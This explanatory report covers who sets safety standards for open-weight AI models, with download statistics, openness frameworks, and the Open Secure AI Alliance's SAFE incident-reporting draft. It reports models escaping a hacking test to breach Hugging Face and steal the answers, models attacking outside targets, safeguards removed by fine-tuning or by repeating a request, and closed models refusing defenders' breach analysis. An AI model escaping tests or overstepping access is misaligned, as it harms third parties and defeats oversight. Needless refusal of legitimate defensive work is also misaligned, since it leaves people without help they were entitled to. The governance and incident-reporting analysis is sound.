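# Who Sets AI Safety Standards for Open Models: US-Led Alliances, Export Controls and Shared Governance Across Jurisdictions

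## What open models and AI safety standards are

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The developer cannot control the copies, which may be on computers in dozens of countries, each with its own laws. The candidates for writing the model's safety rules include the company that trained it, that company's government, an industry group, an international standards body, and the countries where people use the copies.

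*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. Many countries also take no part in the major talks on AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for the United Nations, cites a UN trade agency's count of 118 such countries, mostly in the global South.

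### Weights and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. For a language model, this means running an enormous amount of text through it, comparing each predicted word with the real one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are files that can be copied for almost nothing.

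Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it on a much smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. This lets a small team adapt a general model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Developers use the same method before release to make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a later user can train the refusals away. People who adapt, host or build on someone else's model are called downstream developers, and they get the weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or ModelScope.

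### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish a model's weights, its training data, the code that cleaned the data and ran the training, the code that runs the finished model, the test results and the documentation. Most developers of open models publish the weights but hold back the data and training code. Many still call the result "open source", a label that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rejects for most such releases. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without training code.

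The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition is based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. For a system to qualify, its developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records. Very few well-known models qualify. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers who tested the definition passed five model families, including OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Google's T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral.

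The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) treats a model as either open source or not, and rejects the idea of a spectrum. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the initiative's definition did not gain support and that measuring openness component by component is probably the better approach.

The main scheme for classifying how open a model is comes from the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that hosts software projects shared by many companies. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that are often confused when a model is called "open". Completeness is how many of 17 listed components a developer publishes. Openness is whether each of those components has a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it. The framework sorts releases into three classes, and *MOT*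 (Le Hors, 2026) explains what each class makes possible.

| Class | What the developer must publish | What others can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, a model card and a data card | Use the model, fine-tune it, build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data | Understand the training process, check the developer's benchmark claims |
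| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the data-processing code and intermediate weights | Audit the model from end to end, reproduce a similar one |

A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. A release does not qualify for a class if any component required for that class has a licence restriction, even one meant to prevent harm. White and colleagues therefore count GPT-J, which has an ordinary open-source licence, as open, but they count BLOOM as "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it.

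Neither scheme measures safety. A checklist from the Open Source Initiative describes its definition as a bar across the framework's three classes, but the definition does not match any one class. It requires the data-processing code from Class I and the training code from Class II, yet it makes the model card and evaluation results optional, although Class III requires both. A developer could therefore meet the open-source definition in full without publishing any safety tests. The Open Source Initiative did this deliberately because it regards responsible development as a separate discussion.

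### What publication changes for safety

Once weights are public, the developer cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with millions of downloads a month. A hosting platform can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but copies on private machines and other sites remain. Downstream developers may also never install a corrected version.

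Developers also lose the ability to monitor use when they release a model openly. The provider of a closed model usually runs it on its own servers, where it can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Users can run an open model wherever they like, so the original developer sees none of their requests, and researchers struggle to find out how people use the model.

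Safeguards on open models are easy to remove or weaken. Some are filters outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off. Others are refusals trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can remove those. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues point to evidence that users also accidentally weaken a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the change.

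One promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Results vary, however. Filtering out a whole scientific domain seems to hold up better than filtering out toxic language, and one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that expensive.

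The benefits come from the same loss of central control. Outsiders can examine an open model directly instead of sending it questions through a company's interface, and some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, for instance, independent groups could do safety research on a model close to the best then available. Flaws are more likely to be found when more people look for them, but people can still miss some, and the weights alone do not show what was in the training data.

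Local control matters most to those who would otherwise depend on a foreign supplier. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own machines, which keeps sensitive records on site and prevents the developer from cutting off access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this a sovereignty advantage. Local control also matters for languages and trades too small to interest a large company, because a team that could never afford to train a leading model can still adapt one.

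The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that open models also help security because defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. It gives the example of Hugging Face, which could not use closed models to deal with a cyberattack and relied on open ones. The foundation has an obvious interest in openness, but it concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

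One way to assess a particular release is to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is hard to estimate, and a series of releases that each add a little risk can add a lot in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the extra risk. Many open models fall into this category. The strongest open models are harder to judge, and the same report estimates that they trail the best closed models by less than a year. A single rule for all downloadable models would fit badly because they vary so much in size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others.

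### Standards and law

A standard is an agreed, written way of doing something. Unlike a law, it is voluntary unless a contract, a customer or a statute requires it.

A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has adopted under published voting rules. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A consortium standard needs only the agreement of an industry group's members. One example is the Responsible Generative AI Framework, from a group within the Linux Foundation, which lists nine qualities that a system should have, including safety, privacy and environmental sustainability. A de facto standard is a practice that has become widespread through imitation. For example, researchers proposed the model card, and enough developers copied it that a model without one now seems unusual.

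The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law, and regulators can fine companies that break it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but its purpose is to help developers comply with the Act.

Documents also move between categories. Le Hors reports that the consortium group behind the Responsible Generative AI Framework is contributing to ISO 42003, a handbook to accompany the formal standard ISO/IEC 42001. The Model Openness Framework made model cards, previously a customary practice, a requirement. A licence can change status in a similar way. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and announced that the chipmaker Nvidia would use it for future releases in four model families. In the message *For Approval*, Dolan then asked the Open Source Initiative, on the foundation's behalf, to approve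 the licence.

An AI safety standard typically covers tests, thresholds, documentation and incident reporting, and open weights complicate each of them.

- Tests establish what a model can do and how easily someone can misuse it. For an open model, testers also have to attack the weights themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before publishing it, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.
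- Thresholds are the levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add protections or hold the model back. Since nobody can correct an open release afterwards, there is a case for setting them lower, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, propose.
- Documentation tells downstream developers what the original developer tested, what it found and which uses it advises against. With an open model this may be the only safety measure that reaches them intact.
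- Incident reporting lays down who must tell whom when something goes wrong. The original developer of an open model may never hear of an incident, so much of this work has to fall to the companies that run applications on it.

### Four meanings of "US-centric"

People who call a standards effort US-centric may be making any of four complaints, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia and others launched in July 2026, consists largely of American companies. The Linux Foundation also lists NAVER and SK Telecom of South Korea and SAP and Siemens of Germany among the alliance's first partners.

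A group's membership is a poor guide to who votes on its decisions. The Open Source Initiative brought together more than 100 participants from 27 countries, many of them in the global South, to write its AI definition. The participants could shape the wording, but the Initiative's own board made the final decision to approve the text.

A standards body is also subject to the law of its home country. The Linux Foundation is based in San Francisco and must obey US law, while ISO is based in Geneva. A body incorporated in the United States could give foreign members most of the votes and would still have to comply with a US court order.

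The last complaint is about whose problems the standard addresses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits. Its example is an East African scam that uses mobile money platforms and local languages. Adding delegates from more countries to a committee would not guarantee a test for such scams, and an all-American committee could write a good one if it knew to look for them.

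## Where open models are made, adapted and used

A safety standard for open models affects the companies that train them, the people who adapt them, the businesses that host them and everyone who uses the resulting products. Nobody keeps a register of these groups, so researchers estimate adoption mainly from downloads on Hugging Face.

### Downloads by country of origin

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the most detailed count of language model downloads. It covers about 1,500 models that read and write text, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, and excludes image generators and models that only classify or index. Lambert and Brand assign each model to China, the United States or Europe by the headquarters of the organisation that released it. A download is any request for a model's files, by a person or a program. Up to July 2025, the count uses records that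 Hugging Face supplied for six large developers, with extreme spikes removed. Since then, Lambert and Brand have recorded the totals for every public model daily.

| Region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Share of the total | Share of the year's new downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 56% | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 36% | 32% |
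| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 8% | 6% |

Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. The last column better reflects current use, because the running total still includes models that people have since abandoned. The regional figures add up to about 2.04 billion, but the same report elsewhere gives more than 3 billion for the tracked models over the same period, perhaps because that figure includes the spikes.

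Alibaba's Qwen models have 942 million downloads in this count, about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese developers together have roughly 208 million, less than a third of the American total. Meta's Llama models account for about two-thirds of the American total. A standards body that persuaded only Alibaba and Meta to adopt its standards would reach the developers behind about 70% of the downloads in the table.

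Adaptations are even more lopsided. People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can name its parent model, and Lambert and Brand count derivatives that have more than five downloads and a parent on the list. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The share based on European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%, which leaves about 26% for US models. Qwen alone had 69%, so a weakness in its safety training could carry over into most new adaptations.

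OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, provides a separate and direct measure of use by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Among open models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These data cover only the ten most used open models each month and depend on which customers choose OpenRouter.

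Some American models, however, have been downloaded heavily for their size and age. Lambert and Brand also divide each model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. On this measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 a week after release and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19 after two weeks and 11 after two months. China's DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout, but GLM-5, also Chinese, reached 20 after a month.

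These scores partly reflect how few models between 100 and 250 billion parameters are popular. But in May 2026 the most downloaded model in every size class from 7 to 250 billion parameters was also American. Qwen led among smaller models and DeepSeek among the largest.

### Problems with the counts

Software companies test their code automatically whenever they change it, and each test may download a model again. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. Most of these downloads are of small models because they take the fewest computing resources to load.

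Model size matters when interpreting the Chinese lead in downloads. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads in the ATOM count. In February 2026, six small Qwen models drew as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Models this small are the least likely to reach a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so a standard based on such thresholds would barely affect them. A standard on documentation, privacy or abusive images would affect them much more.

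The count also misses a lot of use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and cloud providers keep their own copies. It excludes downloads from ModelScope, so it probably misses a large amount of use inside China, where people cannot reach Hugging Face, according to the blog post *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. Lambert and Brand accept these limits but argue that the other evidence on use shows the same trends. The OpenRouter data support them on the direction of change but cannot confirm the size of the lead.

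Headquarters are a rough guide to where a model comes from. The ATOM list puts AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States. A model with an American publisher may also be built on a Chinese one. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of the year were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A rule for "American models" would therefore cover many models originally trained by Chinese developers, and the American publishers might know little about that training.

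The ATOM count has no category for India, South Korea, Japan, the Gulf states, Africa or Latin America, so China's 56% is its share of downloads across three regions, not worldwide. The shares depend just as much on which models are counted. The blog post on the 50 most downloaded publishers counted every type of model. Among models with fewer than 100 million parameters, American publishers had 7.05 billion downloads, European publishers 5.3 billion and Chinese publishers 130 million. Many of these small models are older tools for search and classification. The United States still led among models above 7.5 billion parameters, with 43% to China's 32%.

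### Individuals and repackagers

Longpre and colleagues use a stricter method and cover models of every kind. They take Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, count at most one download per user per day, and drop models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They usually count a download only if the model is less than a year old, to exclude old models that only automatic software still requests.

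For models created in the year to August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. India, which the ATOM count leaves out, had 3.4%, more than France and Germany combined. The two largest categories were unaffiliated individuals, with 33.8%, and international or online groups, with 23.8%.

Much of the difference from the ATOM figures arises because these rankings credit each download to whoever published the file, even if another developer trained the original model. Many popular files are quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. One group that publishes such copies, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of recent downloads, slightly more than all American developers together. The original developer may have tested its own release thoroughly, but many people run a version that someone else has altered, and a standard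 that applies only to the original release would not cover those changes.

The same data show that control of the market has shifted. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. In a sample of the most popular models, companies had a 69% share in the years up to 2022 but only 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated users rose from 17% to 39%. Longpre and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that sums the squares of all the market shares. The index fell steeply after the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared and thousands of hobbyists began adapting it. It started to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of recent downloads.

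Unaffiliated developers are hard to fit into industry self-regulation. A consortium recruits organisations, and someone who publishes adaptations from a personal account has no company through which to join. Some of these accounts may belong to people who work for large companies, but nobody knows how many, or where the account holders live. Longpre and colleagues identified countries only for organisations, to protect individuals' privacy. Any claim about which countries a standards body represents therefore has to leave out about a third of the downloads in this count.

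### Later figures and the people behind them

Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put Chinese models at 41% of downloads, a figure Stan (2026) repeated in August in *Hugging Face CEO*. This is between the 17% reported by Longpre and colleagues and the 56% in the ATOM count. The three figures can all be right because they cover different models and periods and are based on data cleaned in different ways.

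Qwen still seems to be growing quickly in more recent counts. Hugging Face's August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. Qwen had more than 170,000 by the start of December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on the platform's autumn report. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in an August statement to Fortune (2026), about twice Hugging Face's count for that month.

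Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Western developers released several well-received models in the autumn, but their downloads are still modest. When the autumn report appeared, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.4 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million, whereas Qwen models had 154 million in February alone.

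The number of derivatives is also becoming a less reliable measure of how many people are involved. In September, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

These figures describe where models come from. The best recent evidence on the people who build with them is a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData. In the survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. About four-fifths of those who answered a question about obstacles were outside North America, after weighting. The challenges developers reported differed by region in ways that matter for a safety standard. Security, privacy or compliance was a challenge for 39% of developers in South Asia, compared with 27% in North America and 18% in Greater China. South Asian developers were also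 more likely than average to say they lacked specialist support.

The regional results have no column for Africa, or for the Middle East apart from Israel. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, urge policymakers to start from a detailed understanding of how people deploy Chinese open models, but that information does not yet exist for much of the world.

### The gap between open and closed models

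Closed models usually reach a new level of capability first. The delay before an open model catches up is the time available to write rules, fix vulnerable software and decide whether anyone should publish the weights of a model that capable. Most estimates published since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put this delay at well under a year.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open models lag behind the most capable models in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months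 earlier. On the networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The network result is weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations, none of which had defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also made little effort to get the open models' best performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. On the other hand, two closed models made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and the tests do not show how soon an open model will match them. Safeguards made little difference, as DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and the testers got past those refusals by asking again.

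Broader measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, and Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five months. But the gap varies a lot between skills. According to 凤凰网, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in one software engineering test, close to the leading model's 74%. In a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most other open models below 10%.

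The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model for questions they have already seen.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. It measures the lag as the time since the first closed model with at least the same score became publicly available, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when the model's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) found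 only one closed model ahead of Kimi on a different Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot launched it in October.

It is less clear that the general gap is shrinking. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The method leaves out unreleased models, so the gap with the strongest closed models may be larger.

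The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, almost three months further behind than Kimi. If that order holds, a Chinese company will usually be the first to publish the weights of a model as capable as closed American models were a few months earlier. A standard on when to withhold weights would then have little effect unless that company followed it.

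## How the Open Secure AI Alliance and similar bodies work

The Open Secure AI Alliance develops security tools and practices for open models and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs or using other software. Nvidia launched it in July 2026, and a week later it had more than 120 members. Nvidia's list of partners does not include Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which publish some of the most capable and most used open models.

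### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face's servers and took the answers to the test. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's engineers asked commercial closed models to help work out what the intruder had done, which required submitting the attacker's code. The models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. It analysed more than 17,000 actions and helped them contain the breach.

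Nvidia used this case to launch the alliance. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. The breach supports that claim, because Hugging Face needed help quickly and closed models refused to provide it. The breach is weaker evidence that open models improve safety overall, because closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version with looser filters, and an open model that rarely refuses defenders will also rarely refuse attackers. However, the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so keeping weights private had not prevented the attack.

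### The July letter and the launch

On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models at the time. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Red Hat, a software company that calls the letter Microsoft's, said it signed because open models had been critical to resolving the Hugging Face breach.

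Nvidia launched the alliance the following Monday with 37 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, the security company CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Z.ai was not among them and, according to The Next Web, was not invited.

### The move to the Linux Foundation

The alliance had passed 120 members by 4 August, when Amazon joined. On 2 September, a little over five weeks after the launch, Nvidia transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* describes the transfer as a way to stop a single vendor from steering the group.

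Nvidia may still have a lot of influence. *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026), an article on the French technology site Goodtech, reported on 7 September that Nvidia had just announced its purchase of Hugging Face. Hugging Face is the main platform for distributing open models and one of the five companies that led the drafting of the alliance's first major proposal, and Nvidia will own it if the deal goes through. Goodtech nevertheless expects the Linux Foundation's neutral governance to keep the alliance's work independent of chipmakers.

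On 14 September, the Linux Foundation (2026) issued a press release about the transfer, and little public news of the alliance has appeared since.

It is not clear how the Open Secure AI Alliance makes decisions. At the time of the transfer, its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had a link for joining but listed no charter, fees, membership tiers, board seats or technical committees. Anyone can comment on the alliance's draft proposals on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the home page gave no rules for deciding which comments to accept.

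Other groups within the Linux Foundation suggest what the rules might look like. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which works on protecting data while a computer is processing it, has a charter and a governing board, and it raises money for shared projects. Under the consortium's membership agreement, every member must also join the foundation, and the board can change the charter only with the foundation's approval. Rules like these make it harder for one company to take over, but they give a US nonprofit a veto over charter changes. "Neutral" in this setting means neutral between companies, which doesn't guarantee neutrality between countries.

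### How SAFE would handle an incident

The alliance's main proposal so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, a system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as the lead drafters. The Linux Foundation published their draft on 4 August as a request for comments, which anyone can respond to. Four days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

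*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and set out seven choices that designers of such systems must make. These include who sends and receives reports, whether to cover near misses, how to enforce reporting and what to do with the results. SAFE's drafters have at least partly answered most of these questions, but enforcement is a weak point.

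Membership would be open to model developers, companies that deploy AI, business customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and cloud and hosting providers. Government agencies would be invited only as "non-controlling observers", according to the draft quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). This wide membership suits open models because the company that runs an agent can keep logs that the model's original developer never sees.

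Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, or breached confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Some near misses would count too. Companies would have to report an incident even if their agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation. This rule seems to be a response to the summer's testing accidents.

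After an incident, the member would preserve the prompts, a record of the agent's tool use, its permissions and credentials, and the versions of the model and safeguards in use. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it uses them, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported the main deadlines in the draft.

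| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Gives an update on how it is fixing the problem |

These notifications would go to the organisations harmed by the incident. They might not reach the developer of the open model the agent used, even though that developer might be the only one able to fix a fault in the original weights.

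SAFE would compare the confidential reports and look for recurring failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says these reviews would cover the whole system, including the model, safeguards, tools, suppliers and the people operating it. It also proposes an independent governance structure so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

Suppose several members report that an agent reached the real internet during a test. SAFE might find that in each case a cloud provider's settings had undone a safeguard the testers relied on. It could then recommend blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones, stopping an agent automatically when the limits of its task are unclear, and having independent checks that the test environment is isolated. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*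 (2026) lists all three among the draft's possible recommendations. SAFE could publish the fixes as reusable tests, detection rules or ready-made configurations, so that other companies would not have to build their own.

### Why companies might not report

SAFE's drafters modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former official at the United Nations Development Programme, explains why pilots trust that system. Their reports go to NASA, a public body that neither regulates them nor competes with their employers. NASA protects their identities, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation gets limited immunity.

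SAFE offers much less protection. Axios found no formal safe harbour in the draft to legally protect companies that disclose damaging information about themselves. A company's lawyers might reasonably worry that a report would help someone sue the company. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This is some evidence of goodwill, but Nvidia helped draft SAFE, and a company can support the idea without being willing to report its own worst failures.

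Accascina also worries that a closed group will keep the lessons to itself. He proposes that individual reports stay confidential while the lessons become public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not have the final say on publication. Making the lessons public matters a great deal for open models, because the many individuals who adapt them would benefit from SAFE only through what it published. Accascina also wants a role for international public institutions, which the draft does not mention.

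In a comment on the essay, a reader named Justin Philip Flores argued that air traffic controllers can see a plane enter the wrong airspace even if the pilot does not report it, but outsiders cannot observe AI companies in the same way. He noted that the public learned of the summer's incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina agreed that this was a good point and replied that SAFE would at least create a common record.

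The definition of an incident will also need work. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group founded by developers of leading models, argued in a May issue brief that reporting schemes need to clearly separate reportable incidents from minor ones, since not every near miss or false alarm deserves a formal report. SAFE's near-miss rule will depend on a similar boundary. If the rule is too broad, members could bury serious cases under trivial ones, but if it is too narrow, it would miss the early warnings that make the aviation system useful.

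OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that preceded the proposal, have not joined the alliance. If they also stay out of SAFE, its reporting rules would not cover a similar accident at either company.

### What members contribute

Members also share software, much of it open source. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes dozens of contributions, which mostly protect the software around a model.

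- HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let an agent or program prove its identity cryptographically. Amazon offers Cedar, a language for writing down exactly what an agent may do.
- Nvidia's OpenShell limits what an agent can see and touch while it runs. Its research project NOOA is meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace.
- Microsoft's PyRIT automates the search for weaknesses in AI systems, and Nvidia's Garak checks language models for data leaks and ways around their safeguards.
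- Mistral has published Shieldstral, a model that classifies content by safety.
- Uber has released parts of a monitoring system that reconstructs how an agent came to take an action. The company uses it for more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

Hugging Face's contribution is Safetensors, a file format for model weights that prevents hidden code from running when someone opens the file. The format is useful to anyone who downloads models from strangers. Hugging Face has offered it to the PyTorch Foundation, so the format's future does not depend on the alliance.

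Few of the contributions concern the safety of the weights themselves. One exception is an evaluation by the coding company Cognition of alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones. According to Nvidia, the evaluation shows that further training can reduce those risks. This suggests that developers of the many American models built on Chinese ones can fix some problems without the original developers' help.

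None of the contributions sets a threshold for withholding a model's weights, so the alliance's work covers only part of what an AI safety standard normally includes. A developer could use all these tools and still publish a model that is dangerous if misused.

Several of the tools also make users more reliant on Nvidia's products. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on OpenShell, Okta is developing examples of agent identity controls for OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's Nemotron models for cyber defence. Anyone can inspect the open parts, but companies that build their defences around one supplier's software may find it expensive to switch later.

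### What the alliance asks of policymakers

In the launch announcement, Nvidia called on regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It opposed blanket restrictions on the most capable open models, arguing that such restrictions would weaken defenders and make everyone depend on a few closed providers. It also asked governments and companies to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and evaluation tools.

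Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards. It supports rigorous evaluation and rules against malicious use, but the announcement did not propose a test that a model must pass before release. Some of the argument may also have addressed the wrong issue. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNBC, as The Next Web reported, that the debate in Washington was about Chinese theft of intellectual property, not openness.

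The members have commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run models, so each new model can increase demand for its chips. Cloud providers can charge for running open models, and security companies can sell protection for the agents built on them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so cheap open alternatives could reduce their profits. Axios reported in July that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

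These interests help predict which side a company takes, but they do not show which side is right. They are also imperfect predictors, since OpenAI and Google signed the July letter despite their closed models.

### Why some companies stayed out

Anthropic has given the clearest reason for not joining. The Stack reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about people turning open models into weapons and wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models. Amodei has also argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can withdraw or update the weights after release.

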